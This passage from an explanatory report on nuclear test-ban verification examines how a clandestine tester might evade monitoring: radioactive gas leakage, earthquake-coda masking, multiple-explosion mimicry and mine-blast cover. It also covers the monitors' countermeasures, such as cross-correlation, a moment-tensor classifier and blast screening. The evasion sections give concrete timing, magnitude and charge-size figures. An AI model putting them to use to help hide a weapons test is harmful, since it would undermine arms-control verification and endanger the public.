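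The evidence from the later tests is weaker. A Japanese station detected xenon about seven weeks after the January 2016 test, and *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* found that winds could have carried it from the test site. Monitors reported no xenon they could link to the September 2016 test. After the September 2017 test, by far the largest, South Korea's nuclear safety commission reported traces of xenon-133 and attributed them to North Korea. The 2006 test was the smallest, at under a kiloton, so a low yield does not guarantee that the gas stays underground.

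### Whether a decoupled test would leak less

A decoupled test would probably leak less gas than a coupled one. Full decoupling keeps the surrounding rock elastic, so the explosion opens few new cracks. *Radionuclide Gas Transport through Nuclear Explosion-Generated Fracture Networks* (Jordan, Stauffer and colleagues, 2015) simulated gas escaping through fractures made by the explosion, and found that the pattern of those fractures strongly affected when the gas reached the surface. If the cavity doesn't collapse, there is also no chimney of broken rock to bring the gas closer to the surface.

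But a coupled explosion partly seals itself in by squeezing the surrounding rock hard enough to close many fractures. A decoupled explosion does not, so the high-pressure gas in its cavity can enter any cracks already in the rock. The pressure falls as the gas cools, but even a modest excess may matter. In *Evaluation of subsurface transport processes of delayed gas signatures*, Carrigan, Sun and Antoun (2022) found in simulations that excess pressure and barometric pumping reinforce each other and bring more gas to the surface.

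There is little direct evidence from nuclear tests in cavities. Mill Yard, a small American test in 1985, took place in a hemispherical chamber with an 11-metre radius. According to the National Research Council, clearing the air from its tunnel released 5.9 curies of radioactive material. This release was deliberate, so it doesn't show how much would have leaked through the rock.

The Physics Experiment 1 chemical explosions in Nevada should provide a better comparison. For the coupled shot in October 2023, the team placed canisters of radioactive xenon-127 inside the explosive. Myers and colleagues report that instruments detected tracer gases in the tunnel within hours and days. *Predicting multiphase flow and tracer transport for an underground chemical explosive test* (Ortiz, Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares gas readings from boreholes with predictions made before the shot. Up to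 about 35 metres from the explosion, most predictions were correct to within a factor of ten. At two of the more distant boreholes, measured concentrations were orders of magnitude higher than predicted, probably because gas moved more easily through one rock layer than earlier measurements had suggested. The model also predicted too much xenon close to the explosion, perhaps because it left out minerals that trap the gas.

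The team had studied the rock in detail and still could not reliably predict how far the gas would travel, so a secret tester could not be sure of predicting it better.

The plans call for radioactive xenon in both decoupled shots as well, but no gas measurements from a decoupled shot are public yet. For now, how much gas a decoupled test would leak probably depends on the rock. A fully decoupled test in intact salt should leak less than a typical coupled test, because salt tends to close its own cracks. There is no good reason to assume the same of a test in fractured hard rock.

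### What inspectors could find at the site

Inspectors on site could look for gas too dilute to detect at a distance. After a 1-kiloton chemical explosion in 1993 released tracer gases underground, modellers predicted that inspectors could detect xenon-133 from a nuclear test even if they started up to several months later. Argon-37 lasts longer, but cosmic rays also produce it in soil, so inspectors would need to find more than the natural amount.

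Timing and weather would affect the results of gas sampling. Carrigan and colleagues recommend starting as soon as possible, while heat from the explosion is still driving gas upwards, and sampling when air pressure is falling. In their experiment, weather changed the tracer concentration almost a hundredfold, and at one sampling point the tracer disappeared when the pressure rose. Xenon sampling is also slow, because a typical sample requires about 2,000 litres of gas, drawn from some 20 cubic metres of ground.

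Radon, a natural radioactive gas, might help inspectors decide where to sample. Radon levels at the surface were 10 to 15 times higher while the team was pumping air into the chimney than afterwards. Inspectors could also follow a plume back to its source. *The characteristic release of noble gases from an underground nuclear explosion* (2019) suggests that air sampling at a distance may find a test more easily than radiation surveys on the ground, and that sampling at night can extend the range.

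None of this would help with a tiny explosion inside a sealed steel vessel, but the residue in the vessel could reveal the yield. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues studied what inspectors could learn by measuring gamma rays from outside. They compared the gamma rays from each fission product with those from plutonium-239. In simplified form, the ratio is

R = A × S × D × (r + kY/m)

where Y is the yield and m is the mass of plutonium. A and k are known constants, S describes how much the vessel blocks each gamma ray, D accounts for decay since the test, and r represents fission products that were already in the plutonium. Inspectors might not know S, D, r or m, so a single ratio can't give them the yield.

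The team trained a machine-learning model to estimate a test's yield from 82 ratios, using 66 million simulated measurements made between a month and a year after the explosion. For yields from 1 gram to 100 kilograms of TNT, its estimates were wrong by 12.4 percent on average. The model could also classify tests as above or below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10 kilograms, it misclassified 2 percent of 13-kilogram tests as below the limit and 13 percent of 9-kilogram tests as above it.

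The zero-yield standard forbids a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the gamma rays do not show directly. But a yield above a few tens of grams implies one, so the method could identify a forbidden 1-kilogram test. It has not been tested on real debris, and it would work only if the state let inspectors place a detector beside the right vessel.

### The Russian stations that went silent

A state can also withhold readings from stations on its own territory. On 8 August 2019, an explosion near Nyonoksa, a missile-testing site in northern Russia, killed at least five nuclear workers. It was an accident, not a weapon test. Hecla and Kemp (2026) conclude in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* that a reactor in the missile went out of control while a crew was recovering it.

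Two days later, the IMS radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, followed by stations farther east. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reports that four stations went silent. Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, list five: Dubna, Kirov, Zalesovo, Peleduy and Bilibino. According to TASS, Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again by 20 August and sending the missing data.

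Russian officials first blamed a communications fault, then argued that sharing the data was voluntary. That legal argument had some weight because the treaty was not in force. Reuters reported that Russia also told the CTBTO the accident was none of its business.

A deliberate shutdown is still the best explanation. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation that five stations were extremely unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. That does not rule out a shared network fault, but such a fault would not explain why the stations in the plume's expected path stopped sending data while two in the far east, well away from it, kept working. The Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the missile test, so it could stop the data and had a reason to, because the mix of isotopes could have revealed details of the reactor.

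The shutdown did not conceal the accident. Russia's own weather service reported four short-lived fission products in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, which showed that a chain reaction had occurred. The missing data also drew attention to the plume. But Russia is so large that the gas could travel for days before reaching a foreign station, while it became more dilute and its xenon-135 decayed. A smaller country would have less control over the evidence because its gas would soon cross a border.

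The CTBTO has continued to work with the Russian operators. In April 2026 it scheduled a training course with the Defence Ministry's monitoring service at Dubna, according to the CTBTO's *Technical Training for Russian-Speaking Station Operators of Radionuclide Monitoring Stations*.

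## Hiding a test in the signals of an earthquake

A tester could also hide an explosion's full-strength seismic waves under the stronger waves of an earthquake. In this "hide-in-earthquake" scenario, the tester seals a device underground, waits for a large earthquake nearby and fires while the earthquake's waves are still passing the monitoring stations. By the early 1970s, the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency was paying seismologists to estimate how often this could work.

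An earthquake can cover an explosion for minutes because waves that have bounced and scattered inside the Earth keep arriving after the first P wave. Seismologists call this gradually weakening tail the coda. To stay hidden, the explosion's P wave has to reach the stations after the earthquake's waves begin and before the coda becomes too weak to cover it.

### Timing and distance

If the explosion's P wave reaches any station before the earthquake's, that station records it against ordinary background noise. Filson pointed out in *On Estimating the Effect of Asian Earthquake Codas* (1973) that a tester can avoid this by firing when the earthquake's P wave reaches the test site. The explosion's P wave then cannot arrive before the earthquake's anywhere on Earth.

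The delay makes the test harder to hide if the earthquake is far away. A P wave takes about 9 minutes to travel 50 degrees around the Earth, or roughly 5,600 kilometres. At a station equally far from the earthquake and the test site, the explosion's signal would arrive 9 minutes into the earthquake's coda, when the coda would be much weaker. The best place to test is therefore inside an earthquake zone, where the delay is short.

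Filson used records from the Large Aperture Seismic Array (LASA) in Montana to estimate how long earthquakes could hide an explosion of magnitude 5.5. Between 1963 and 1972, earthquakes in the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, could have hidden such an explosion at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk from LASA for at most 205 minutes in total. For an explosion in the Kurils themselves, the total was about 2,000 minutes. That is still only 0.04 percent of the decade, so an earthquake would almost certainly not hide a test fired at a random time.

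### How large an earthquake and how long a wait

To measure how long the cover lasts, Filson took LASA's record of a presumed Soviet test of magnitude 5.5 and made weaker copies, down to magnitude 3.4. He added a copy every 20 seconds to the records of real earthquakes, then ran a standard detection program and counted the explosions it missed. For explosions and earthquakes both in the Kurils, the number missed, N, lay between two limits of the form

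N = A e^(1.2d)

where d is the earthquake's magnitude minus the explosion's. A is 4.5 for the upper limit and 1.1 for the lower. Multiplying N by 20 seconds gives the length of the cover.

| Earthquake larger than explosion by | Shortest cover | Longest cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 magnitude units | 40 seconds | 2.7 minutes |
| 1.0 | 1.2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1.5 | 2.2 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 2.0 | 4 minutes | 17 minutes |

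Nobody knows in advance how quickly a particular coda will fade, so a careful tester has to plan for the shortest time it might hide an explosion, which leaves far fewer opportunities. Filson found about 300 two-minute periods in the decade when LASA might have missed a magnitude 5.0 explosion in the Kurils, but only about 10 when it almost certainly would have. By the formula, a dependable two-minute period requires an earthquake of about magnitude 6.4.

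Ten periods in ten years means an average wait of about a year, or longer if several came from one large earthquake. The Kurils are also among the most seismically active places on Earth. A magnitude 5.0 explosion has a yield of about 5 kilotons by the standard hard-rock formula, or 19 kilotons with the Nevada constant, which may suit an earthquake zone better. Smaller tests can be hidden by smaller earthquakes, which are more common. If earthquakes become ten times as frequent with each one-unit drop in magnitude, the wait for a magnitude 4.0 explosion would be about five weeks.

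These figures apply to one array, and Filson warned against treating them as estimates for a worldwide network. More stations would leave fewer periods when a test could be hidden. The National Research Council expected a tester to wait years with the device in place, and then to have very little time to confirm that a large earthquake had occurred nearby. Automatic earthquake-warning systems now make confirming the earthquake easier than it was in 1973, but they don't shorten the wait. A mine blast is more convenient cover because the tester can schedule it.

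*Seismological evasion*, a 1985 report for the US Department of Energy, counted the tester as successful only if the chance of detection at three or more stations was below 10 percent, and the monitor as successful only if it was above 90 percent, so an explosion with an even chance of detection is a success for neither. The tester therefore has to choose a yield well below what an average earthquake coda would hide, then reduce it further in case the coda is unusually weak or the explosion's signal unusually strong.

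### Separating the two signals

A worldwide network makes the scheme harder because each station records a different mixture of the two events. A station close to the explosion and far from the earthquake receives the explosion's waves relatively strongly. The Earth's core can also help monitors, because it bends P waves away from some parts of the surface and focuses them on others. In *Hide-in-Earthquake Countermeasures using Earthquake P Shadow Zone and Explosion PKP Caustic Zone* (1975), Blandford, Sweetser and Cohen proposed using stations in the earthquake's "shadow" where the core also focuses waves from the explosion. This requires the two events to be well apart, because waves from events in the same place follow the same paths to every station.

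Arrays can separate waves by direction. A computer shifts each seismometer's record to allow for the time a wave from the suspected test site would take to cross the array, then adds the records. Waves from the test site line up and reinforce each other, while waves from elsewhere partly cancel. This "steering" explains much of the tenfold difference between Filson's totals for Semipalatinsk and the Kurils, which lie about 50 degrees apart as seen from LASA. Steering works less well late in the coda, when the earthquake's scattered waves are too irregular to cancel neatly.

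Monitors can also filter out low frequencies. Large earthquakes release much of their energy at low frequency, and the ground absorbs high frequencies over long distances, so a distant earthquake produces relatively little high-frequency shaking that could hide a nearby explosion. Filson's experiment did not use this method, because LASA's standard filter kept only waves between about 0.9 and 1.4 hertz. By 1988, OTA no longer considered the scenario a credible threat, partly because newer instruments could filter out low frequencies and partly because nobody could predict earthquakes. But OTA acknowledged that high frequencies might not reach distant stations, so ruling out hidden tests of a few kilotons might require stations inside the Soviet Union.

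The most sensitive method is waveform cross-correlation, which searches a record for signals with the same shape as an earlier event. The earlier record is called the template. A computer slides it along the new data and calculates how well the two match, with 1 meaning a perfect match. If a copy of the template with amplitude a lies in unrelated noise with amplitude n, the score is about

c = a/√(a² + n²)

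When the noise is ten times stronger than the signal, c is about 0.1. This still stands out, because unrelated noise would typically score only about 0.03 on a record with 1,000 independent measurements. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) reports events that the method revealed and that followed North Korea's announced tests of February 2013 and January 2016, and discusses whether they were aftershocks or hidden tests.

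The method works best where monitors already have good templates. In Science News' *If another country tested nuclear weapons, here's how we'd know*, the seismologist Lay said that a country could not hide even a very small explosion at a site where hundreds of past tests had allowed careful calibration. A tester can avoid those templates by using a new site, but would have to prepare it in an earthquake zone without attracting attention.

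A monitor that detects an extra signal in the coda must still work out what caused it. A large earthquake sets off many smaller ones, and an explosion among them could be mistaken for an aftershock. The coda also makes the explosion's S waves appear stronger, which could make its ratio of P to S waves look more like an earthquake's. Filson set this identification problem aside. Of the nine false detections in his earthquake records, five were reflections from the surface and two came from another small event, so a real monitor would have had to examine such signals one by one.

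### The 2012 conclusion and the 2025 experiment

In 2012, the National Research Council judged that hiding a test in an earthquake was unlikely to succeed. It argued that filtering, arrays and records from the nearest regional stations could separate the signals of a small explosion from those of a large earthquake, and that the long wait for a suitable earthquake made the plan impractical. Apart from tests too small to detect, the only methods it still took seriously were cavity decoupling and mine masking.

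Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, later tested the claim about separating signals (Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz, *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*, 2025). They took records of explosions in Nevada from NVAR, an array in the International Monitoring System, scaled them down to represent smaller explosions, and added them to real seismic data thousands of times. Some copies overlapped with earthquakes, and others fell in periods with no known earthquake. The team then searched the combined data using cross-correlation, with the explosion records as templates. The data came from two separate months in 2019 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?*, 2025).

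In ordinary background noise, the detector found 97 percent of the signals representing a shallow explosion of 1.7 tonnes, but only 37 percent when they overlapped with earthquake signals. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) reports that this loss occurs when an earthquake happens within 100 seconds of the explosion and about 250 kilometres away. In earthquake swarms, where similar small earthquakes follow one another closely, overlap reduced detection from 92 to 16 percent, which suggests that earthquake catalogues may omit many small events.

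The loss probably has two causes. First, the earthquake raises the noise, which lowers the score. If n grows from ten to fifty times the signal, c drops from 0.1 to 0.02 and no longer stands out. Second, earthquake waves can partly resemble the template. *Why Waveform Correlation Sometimes Fail* (Carmichael, 2015) had already explained that such waves trigger false alarms, especially at the low thresholds that monitors need for small explosions. If monitors raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, they miss more of the real explosions.

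The experiment made detection easier in one way, because the hidden signals were exact, scaled copies of the detector's template. A new explosion, even at the same site, would match the template less closely. But the scaling may also have made detection harder, because a real small explosion has a higher corner frequency than a large one and so produces relatively more high-frequency energy. Carmichael told the Seismological Society of America that the team had not simulated the signals from scratch because too little is known about the high frequencies.

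The results disprove the general claim that earthquakes cannot hide explosions, but they do not show that an earthquake could hide a 1-kiloton test. An explosion of 1.7 tonnes is nearly 600 times smaller. With the Nevada constant and a slope of 1.0, its magnitude is about 1.3, compared with 4.05 for 1 kiloton. Hiding the larger explosion equally well would require an earthquake about 2.8 magnitude units larger, and such earthquakes are roughly 600 times rarer. A 1-kiloton test would also reach many more stations. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that an earthquake can hide an explosion only if no more than one array could have detected the explosion even without the earthquake, and no radioactive material escapes.

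A tester might combine this method with a cavity. At low frequencies, a fully decoupled test of about 120 tonnes would produce a signal similar to that of a coupled 1.7-tonne explosion. Small earthquakes, which are common in many regions, could then hide its signal. But the test would still be well below a kiloton, and the tester would have to build the cavity in an earthquake zone.

The experiment also measured the chance of detection only for signals that already overlapped. To make them overlap, a tester would have to recognise a suitable earthquake and fire within 100 seconds, or be lucky. Carmichael thought it unlikely that a coinciding earthquake would completely hide an explosion, because monitors also look for other evidence, such as radioactive gas. He presented the work mainly as a way to calculate how much background earthquakes reduce the chance of detection. This matters in North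 Korea, where additional instruments have revealed more small earthquakes near the test site than seismologists had expected.

Defenders of the 2012 conclusion appear not to have published a rebuttal. The closest thing to a follow-up at higher yields supports the sceptics. Sanina and Kitov (2025), in *Is it possible to hide the DPRK explosions in the Tohoku earthquake signals as noise?*, added records of North Korea's six nuclear tests to records of the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck Japan in 2011. Using cross-correlation and detection procedures similar to those of the International Data Centre, they could still detect only the largest test, from September 2017. They concluded that an earthquake of that size in the same place as a test could completely hide an explosion of magnitude 6.0, which is over 100 kilotons by the standard formula.

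So a large enough earthquake can hide a test of many kilotons. But earthquakes of magnitude 9 occur somewhere in the world only about once every 25 years, and a tester would need one within range of a prepared site. This wait is still the main obstacle to hiding a planned test of a kiloton or more, and the council's argument about it is stronger than its argument that seismic methods can separate the signals.

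### Imitating an earthquake with several explosions

A tester could avoid waiting for an earthquake by firing several explosions in sequence to imitate one. The idea dates from when monitors relied heavily on comparing body-wave magnitude, mb, with surface-wave magnitude, Ms. To pass as an earthquake, the sequence has to raise Ms, lower mb, or both.

*Seismic Discrimination* (Davies, 1973) reported a simulation of eight explosions over 9 seconds. The first three were small, with amplitudes 5 to 23 percent of the largest, which came 7 seconds after the start. At the time, seismologists measured mb from the first few cycles of the P wave, before the larger explosions had contributed much, so the sequence's mb was 0.6 units lower than that of the largest explosion alone. Surface waves have periods of around 20 seconds, so delays of a few seconds hardly separated them. Their combined amplitude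 was about three times that of the largest single wave, which raised Ms by 0.4 units. The combined event fell among the earthquakes on a plot of Ms against mb, and its long, complicated P wave also looked like an earthquake's.

OTA dismissed the trick because it works only if the P wave is measured over a single cycle, and measuring several cycles reveals the explosion. A sequence of explosions also resembles an earthquake only over a limited range of distances, so the trick would fail against a network with stations at many distances. The National Research Council added that the proposal dated from when identification used waves of only two periods, about 1 and 20 seconds, and that it fails against modern digital records, which cover a broad range of periods.

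Stations close to the explosions are especially useful. As Davies noted, surface waves there contain more high-frequency energy, so waves from separate explosions should interfere more visibly instead of merging into one large wave. Close stations also record the high-frequency P and S waves that analysts now use to identify small events. Each explosion adds P and S waves in roughly the ratio typical of explosions, so setting off more explosions should not produce the relatively strong S waves of an earthquake.

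The tester would also make the event easier to detect. In the simulation, the amplitudes of the eight explosions added up to nearly four times that of the largest. Concealing one test this way means digging and sealing several shafts, any of which could leak.

### A statistical classifier for explosions and earthquakes

A newer method identifies an event from how the rock moved at its source. Seismologists summarise this movement in a moment tensor, a set of six numbers that they calculate from records at several stations. Explosions push the rock outward instead of shearing it, even when they are set off in sequence to imitate an earthquake, so a moment tensor should help identify these imitations too.

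In 2024, Mark Hoggard of the Australian National University and colleagues there and at Los Alamos published a classifier based on moment tensors in *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere*. The classifier first removes the effect of an event's size, which turns the six numbers into a point on the surface of a sphere in six-dimensional space. Explosions cluster in one part of this surface and earthquakes in another. The team found that the clusters were elongated, not round as earlier methods had assumed, so the classifier fits an elongated shape to each and calculates which cluster a new event more probably belongs to.

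The team reports that its classifier correctly identified 99 percent of explosions and 98 percent of earthquakes in the western United States. It misidentified two of the 140 known explosions: the Crowdie nuclear test of 5 May 1983 and DAG-1, a chemical explosion in a deep borehole on 20 July 2018. Hoggard told Lab Online (*Underground nuclear tests now 99% detectable, scientists say*, 2024) that the success rate on these explosions had previously been 82 percent, which would mean about 25 errors. The new method also identified all six North Korean tests, some of which older methods had misclassified.

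That is a large improvement, but with two errors in 140, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. The North Korean results are encouraging because they come from a different region, though there are only six. Vipul Silwal, a seismologist who was not involved, told Eos that the analysis depends on every event labelled as an earthquake having been one, and suggested testing the method on synthetic events of known origin. Hoggard acknowledged that the moment tensors contain errors and planned to recalculate them.

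The error rate for earthquakes matters more in routine monitoring, because earthquakes are so much more common than tests. If the classifier mistook 2 percent of the 21 or so daily events above mb 4.0 for explosions, it would produce about 150 false alarms a year. A false alarm can have political consequences, as it did in 1997 when an earthquake in the Kara Sea led to an American accusation. The team therefore recommends using the classifier alongside other discriminants to screen out events that are clearly earthquakes. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?*, the classifier needs only standard seismic data and runs fast enough for monitoring in near real time.

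Headlines that called underground tests "99% detectable" confused identification with detection. The classifier works only after stations have detected an event and recorded it clearly enough to calculate a moment tensor. It would therefore help little with a 1.7-tonne explosion that a single array could barely detect, or with a larger one hidden in an earthquake's coda.

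## Disguising a test as a mine blast

A mine operator chooses when to blast, so a tester using a blast as cover avoids the long wait for a suitable earthquake. The simplest plan is to set off a small nuclear device and claim it was a chemical explosion. Another is to fire the device deep below a mine at the same moment as a large blast there, so that the signals merge. With either plan, the tester can also put the device in a cavity to weaken its signal. How well these plans work depends on how strongly mine blasts shake the ground, and they shake it much less than the amount of explosive suggests.

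### Ripple firing

Miners want to break rock into pieces they can load, and shaking the ground doesn't help, so they divide a large blast among many holes and fire the charges in sequence, a few hundredths of a second apart. This is called ripple firing. Hedlin and Khalturin's *Study of Anomalous Mine Blasts* describes a blast on 11 August 1999 at the Sibirginsky coal pit in the Kuzbass, a mining region in western Siberia. Workers loaded 545 tonnes of explosive into 225 holes about 41 metres deep. They fired neighbouring holes 35 milliseconds apart and successive rows 70 milliseconds apart.

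At a distant station, the P waves from the separate charges arrive at slightly different times and partly cancel. The signal's strength then depends mainly on how much explosive goes off at one moment. Khalturin and colleagues put this at about 1 percent of the total in a large blast. If amplitude is proportional to charge, this lowers the magnitude by two units. Blasts of over 1,000 tonnes in Wyoming's surface coal mines have a magnitude of about 2, whereas 1,000 tonnes fired at once underground would produce about 4. Builders in Zhuhai, China, used more than 11,000 tonnes to level a hilltop for an airport, and the blast had a magnitude of 3.1, about the same as a single 9-tonne charge in Kazakhstan.

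Ripple firing also leaves a pattern in the frequencies of the signal. If a mine fires N equal charges at equal intervals of τ seconds, their combined amplitude at frequency f is that of one charge multiplied by

|sin(πNfτ) / sin(πfτ)|

In *Seismic Monitoring of Blasting Activity in Russia*, Hedlin simulated a Siberian blast with 50 rows fired 50 milliseconds apart. For those numbers, the formula gives a combined wave at around 2 hertz that is at most about three times as large as the wave from a single row. At 0.2 hertz, the combined wave is 32 times as large as a single row's, because the whole blast lasts only half a wave cycle and the waves from the rows are almost in step. This helps explain why ripple-fired blasts combine weak P waves with strong, slow surface waves.

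The formula also gives dips every 0.4 hertz, set by the blast's total duration of 2.5 seconds, and peaks at multiples of 20 hertz, set by the delay between rows. These appear as regular bands throughout the recording. A single explosion produces no such bands, but irregular delays can also blur or erase them, so their absence does not prove that all the explosive went off at once.

Some mines fire much more than 1 percent at a time. *Large Mining Blasts from the Kursk Mining Region, Russia* (Leith, Adushkin and Spivak, 1997) reports that the Kursk iron mines traditionally set off a whole row of charges at once. In a 318-tonne blast there in August 1994, one row contained about 21 tonnes, or 7 percent of the total. Such blasts give a tester better cover, but the Kursk mines had begun switching to shorter rows to reduce shaking.

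### How many blasts are large enough to notice

In the early 1990s, some seismologists feared that mine blasts would overwhelm test-ban monitoring. Khalturin and colleagues estimated that the United States, Russia, China and several other mining countries used about 5 million tonnes of explosive a year, including a few hundred blasts that used more than 1,000 tonnes each and thousands that used between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. If miners had fired all the explosive in each of these blasts at once, thousands of blasts a year would have exceeded magnitude 3.5. In practice, stations could detect only about a hundredth as many blasts as such calculations implied. Hedlin and Khalturin cite a worldwide estimate of 100 to 200 blasts a year above magnitude 3.5.

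The United States sets off about 30 blasts of more than 50 tonnes every day, according to a 1992 survey by Richards and colleagues that the National Research Council cites. Several a month reach about 1,000 tonnes. Yet only about 10 American blasts a year exceed magnitude 3.5, according to Khalturin and colleagues.

The council looked for mining regions in the treaty organisation's bulletins for 2007 and 2008. It picked out six regions where all the events happened in daylight, because earthquakes are equally common by day and night.

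| Region | Events listed, 2007–08 | Largest mb |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, United States | 250 | 3.9 |
| Siberia, Russia (including the Kuzbass) | 157 | 3.9 |
| South-western Russia (Kursk area) | 34 | 3.6 |
| Eastern Australia | 33 | 4.0 |
| Zouirat, Mauritania | 22 | 3.7 |
| Northern Kazakhstan | 12 | 3.5 |

The magnitudes are probably somewhat too high, because most were measured at a single station. When a signal is so weak that only one station detects it, it was usually stronger at that station than at the others.

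The international bulletin often omits even large mine blasts. Miners in the Kuzbass set off more than 400 blasts above 100 tonnes in 1999, and a regional network located over 800 blasts in the wider area between January 1995 and February 2000. For those years, the bulletin contained only four events there that Hedlin and Khalturin could identify as mine blasts.

The amount of cover that mine blasts provide also changes with the economy and blasting methods. Russia's use of explosives fell from about 2 million tonnes in 1990 to 700,000 in 1994, according to Leith and colleagues. More precise electronic timing should further reduce the shaking from blasts, and a working group that the council cites expected it to bring many of the largest blasts below magnitude 3.5.

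### Claiming that a small test was a chemical explosion

Seismic records alone could hardly refute a claim that a nuclear test was a chemical charge fired all at once. In 1993 the United States fired a chemical charge of about 1 kiloton in Nevada. Murphy and Barker report that studies comparing it with nearby nuclear tests found no significant difference in the seismic source between 0.36 and 100 hertz, except in strength. They estimate that a chemical explosion produces about twice as much seismic signal per tonne as a nuclear one, so a 100-tonne nuclear test might pass for a 50-tonne chemical charge. Khalturin and colleagues found no such difference, which would make the equivalent charge 100 tonnes.

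The tester would have to explain why so much explosive was fired at once. Quarries used to do this in "coyote blasting", packing a tunnel with explosive and setting it all off together. One quarry in California fired up to 450 tonnes this way in the 1950s. The practice was dangerous, and by the 1990s it had almost disappeared from American quarries. The tester could instead describe the explosion as research, since the United States openly fires single charges of about 16 tonnes in its monitoring experiments.

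An accident would be a more convenient excuse. Hedlin and Khalturin write that large parts of a mine blast quite often detonate together accidentally, and that monitors might mistake a nuclear test for such an accident. *Seismic Impact of Industrial Blasts in Western Siberia and Induced Seismicity* reports many blasts with stronger signals than expected for their charges, and attributes this to holes in different rows going off at the same moment. The excuse would become less believable each time the tester used it, and it would not explain radioactive xenon.

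Testing in a mining area is not enough to hide an explosion of a kiloton or more. On 4 September 1972 the Soviet Union set off a 2.1-kiloton nuclear explosion for civil purposes among the mines of the Kola Peninsula. An American analyst later described it as an evasive test, but the council points out that 47 stations recorded it at magnitude 4.6.

### Firing a device beneath a large blast

A tester who hides a single explosion inside a ripple-fired blast has to keep it small compared with the blast. In 1993, Smith combined recordings of mine blasts with recordings of single explosions and looked for features that would reveal the single explosion. According to the council, he concluded that a deep single charge should not exceed 10 percent of the total explosive.

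The council derives two limits from this rule. In its summary, it says the largest mine blasts could hide a few hundred tonnes of nuclear yield or less, about 10 percent of the explosive in a blast of several thousand tonnes. Elsewhere it takes 10 percent of the nuclear yield that would produce the same seismic magnitude as the blast. A blast of mb 3.9 has about the same magnitude as a coupled nuclear explosion of 200 tonnes in stable rock or 600 tonnes in a tectonically active region, so it could hide only 20 to 60 tonnes.

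The lower range is more believable. By the standard hard-rock formula, a 200-tonne nuclear explosion beneath a 2,000-tonne mine blast would have a magnitude of about 3.9 on its own. The mine blast would have a magnitude of only 2.9 to 3.4, because ripple firing typically lowers the magnitude by 1.5 to 2 units. The waves from the nuclear explosion would be roughly 4 to 12 times larger than those from the blast meant to hide it.

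Depth is another difficulty. The largest mine blasts take place in surface mines, in holes a few tens of metres deep, but a nuclear device must be buried much deeper to contain its radioactive gas. From 1970 onwards, the United States buried every Nevada test at least 183 metres down. The tester would therefore need a deep mine beneath a surface mine, and the council thinks such an operation could involve thousands of people.

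A deep mine that already sets off large blasts would be simpler. The council considers underground blasts of more than 10 tonnes unusual, but Russia has fired much larger ones. A blast of about 690 tonnes at the Tashtagol iron mine in the Kuzbass on 26 November 2000 had a magnitude of 3.1, and an underground blast on the Kola Peninsula in 1996 used 350 tonnes. Mines like these could provide the depth and the cover, although the signals from their blasts are still modest.

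### Hiding a decoupled 1-kiloton test

Testing in a cavity reduces the signal that the mine blast has to hide. A decoupled 1-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 2.6, similar to a coupled 14-tonne nuclear explosion. By Murphy and Barker's estimate, about 7 tonnes of chemical explosive fired at once would produce the same signal.

Murphy and Barker estimated the size of ripple-fired blast that would match a decoupled test by comparing the signal they expected from the test with recordings of three blasts, of 12, 27 and 70 tonnes, at two mines in the Caucasus. A ripple-fired blast of about 70 tonnes would match a decoupled 1-kiloton test at a depth of 987 metres, and one of about 95 tonnes would match a test at 245 metres. The estimates from individual blasts ranged from 40 to 170 tonnes.

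A blast whose signal only equals the test's would hide it poorly, because the test would contribute about half of the combined signal in one sharp pulse. To keep the test's signal to 10 percent of the blast's, the tester would need a blast with a magnitude of about 3.6. Assuming the signal grows in proportion to the charge, this would take 700 to 950 tonnes of explosives. It may well take more, because very large blasts seem to produce even less signal per tonne than blasts of around 100 tonnes.

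A careful tester should plan on a blast of roughly 1,000 tonnes of explosive. Applying Smith's 10 percent to the weight of explosive gives only 70 to 140 tonnes, which is close to the size that just matches the test's signal. Only about 100 to 200 blasts a year worldwide are strong enough, and they come from a few well-known regions.

The cover blast could also draw attention to the test site. The decoupled test alone would be too weak for the International Monitoring System (IMS) to detect reliably, but a blast of magnitude 3.6 would probably appear in the international bulletin. Masking therefore makes most sense where other nearby stations would detect the decoupled test anyway.

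### Checking a blast against the mine's record

Mines that blast often give monitors many examples of what a normal blast looks like. Analysts can compare a new recording with earlier ones from the same pit, using waveform cross-correlation to measure small differences in shape, location and timing. They can also check whether the event fits the mine's schedule. In the first half of 1992, the Lebedinsky mine at Kursk fired most of its large blasts on alternate Thursdays, nearly always at noon or half past twelve. Kitov also used timing when he attributed most of the 30 small events he found in three days around Lop Nor to mining and other industry. But a tester who controls the mine can follow its usual schedule.

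Hedlin tested a screening method on 178 blasts from the Kuzbass and neighbouring mines. His software compared the strongest short-period P wave in the first 10 seconds with the slower surface waves. It flagged one blast, in which the P waves were unusually strong and a sharp pulse arrived about 3 seconds after the start. Hedlin thought part of the explosive had probably gone off all at once, but he had no records from the mine to confirm it.

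A flagging rate of one in 178, or 0.6 percent, is low enough for analysts to examine each flagged case. It does not show how often the method would catch a hidden test, because the sample contained no known ones. Hedlin also simulated single charges of 100 to 500 tonnes beneath a routine blast. Larger charges produced surface waves that were weaker relative to the P waves, which should make such charges easier to flag. However, he placed the charges only 15 to 25 metres down, much too shallow to contain a nuclear test, and did not calculate the smallest charge the method would detect.

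The method also depended almost entirely on the IMS seismic station at Zalesovo, the only one within 500 kilometres of the Siberian mines. Russia runs the station and could cut off its data, as it apparently did with the radionuclide station there in 2019. Data from regional networks would partly make up for the loss.

Other evidence can support the seismic record:

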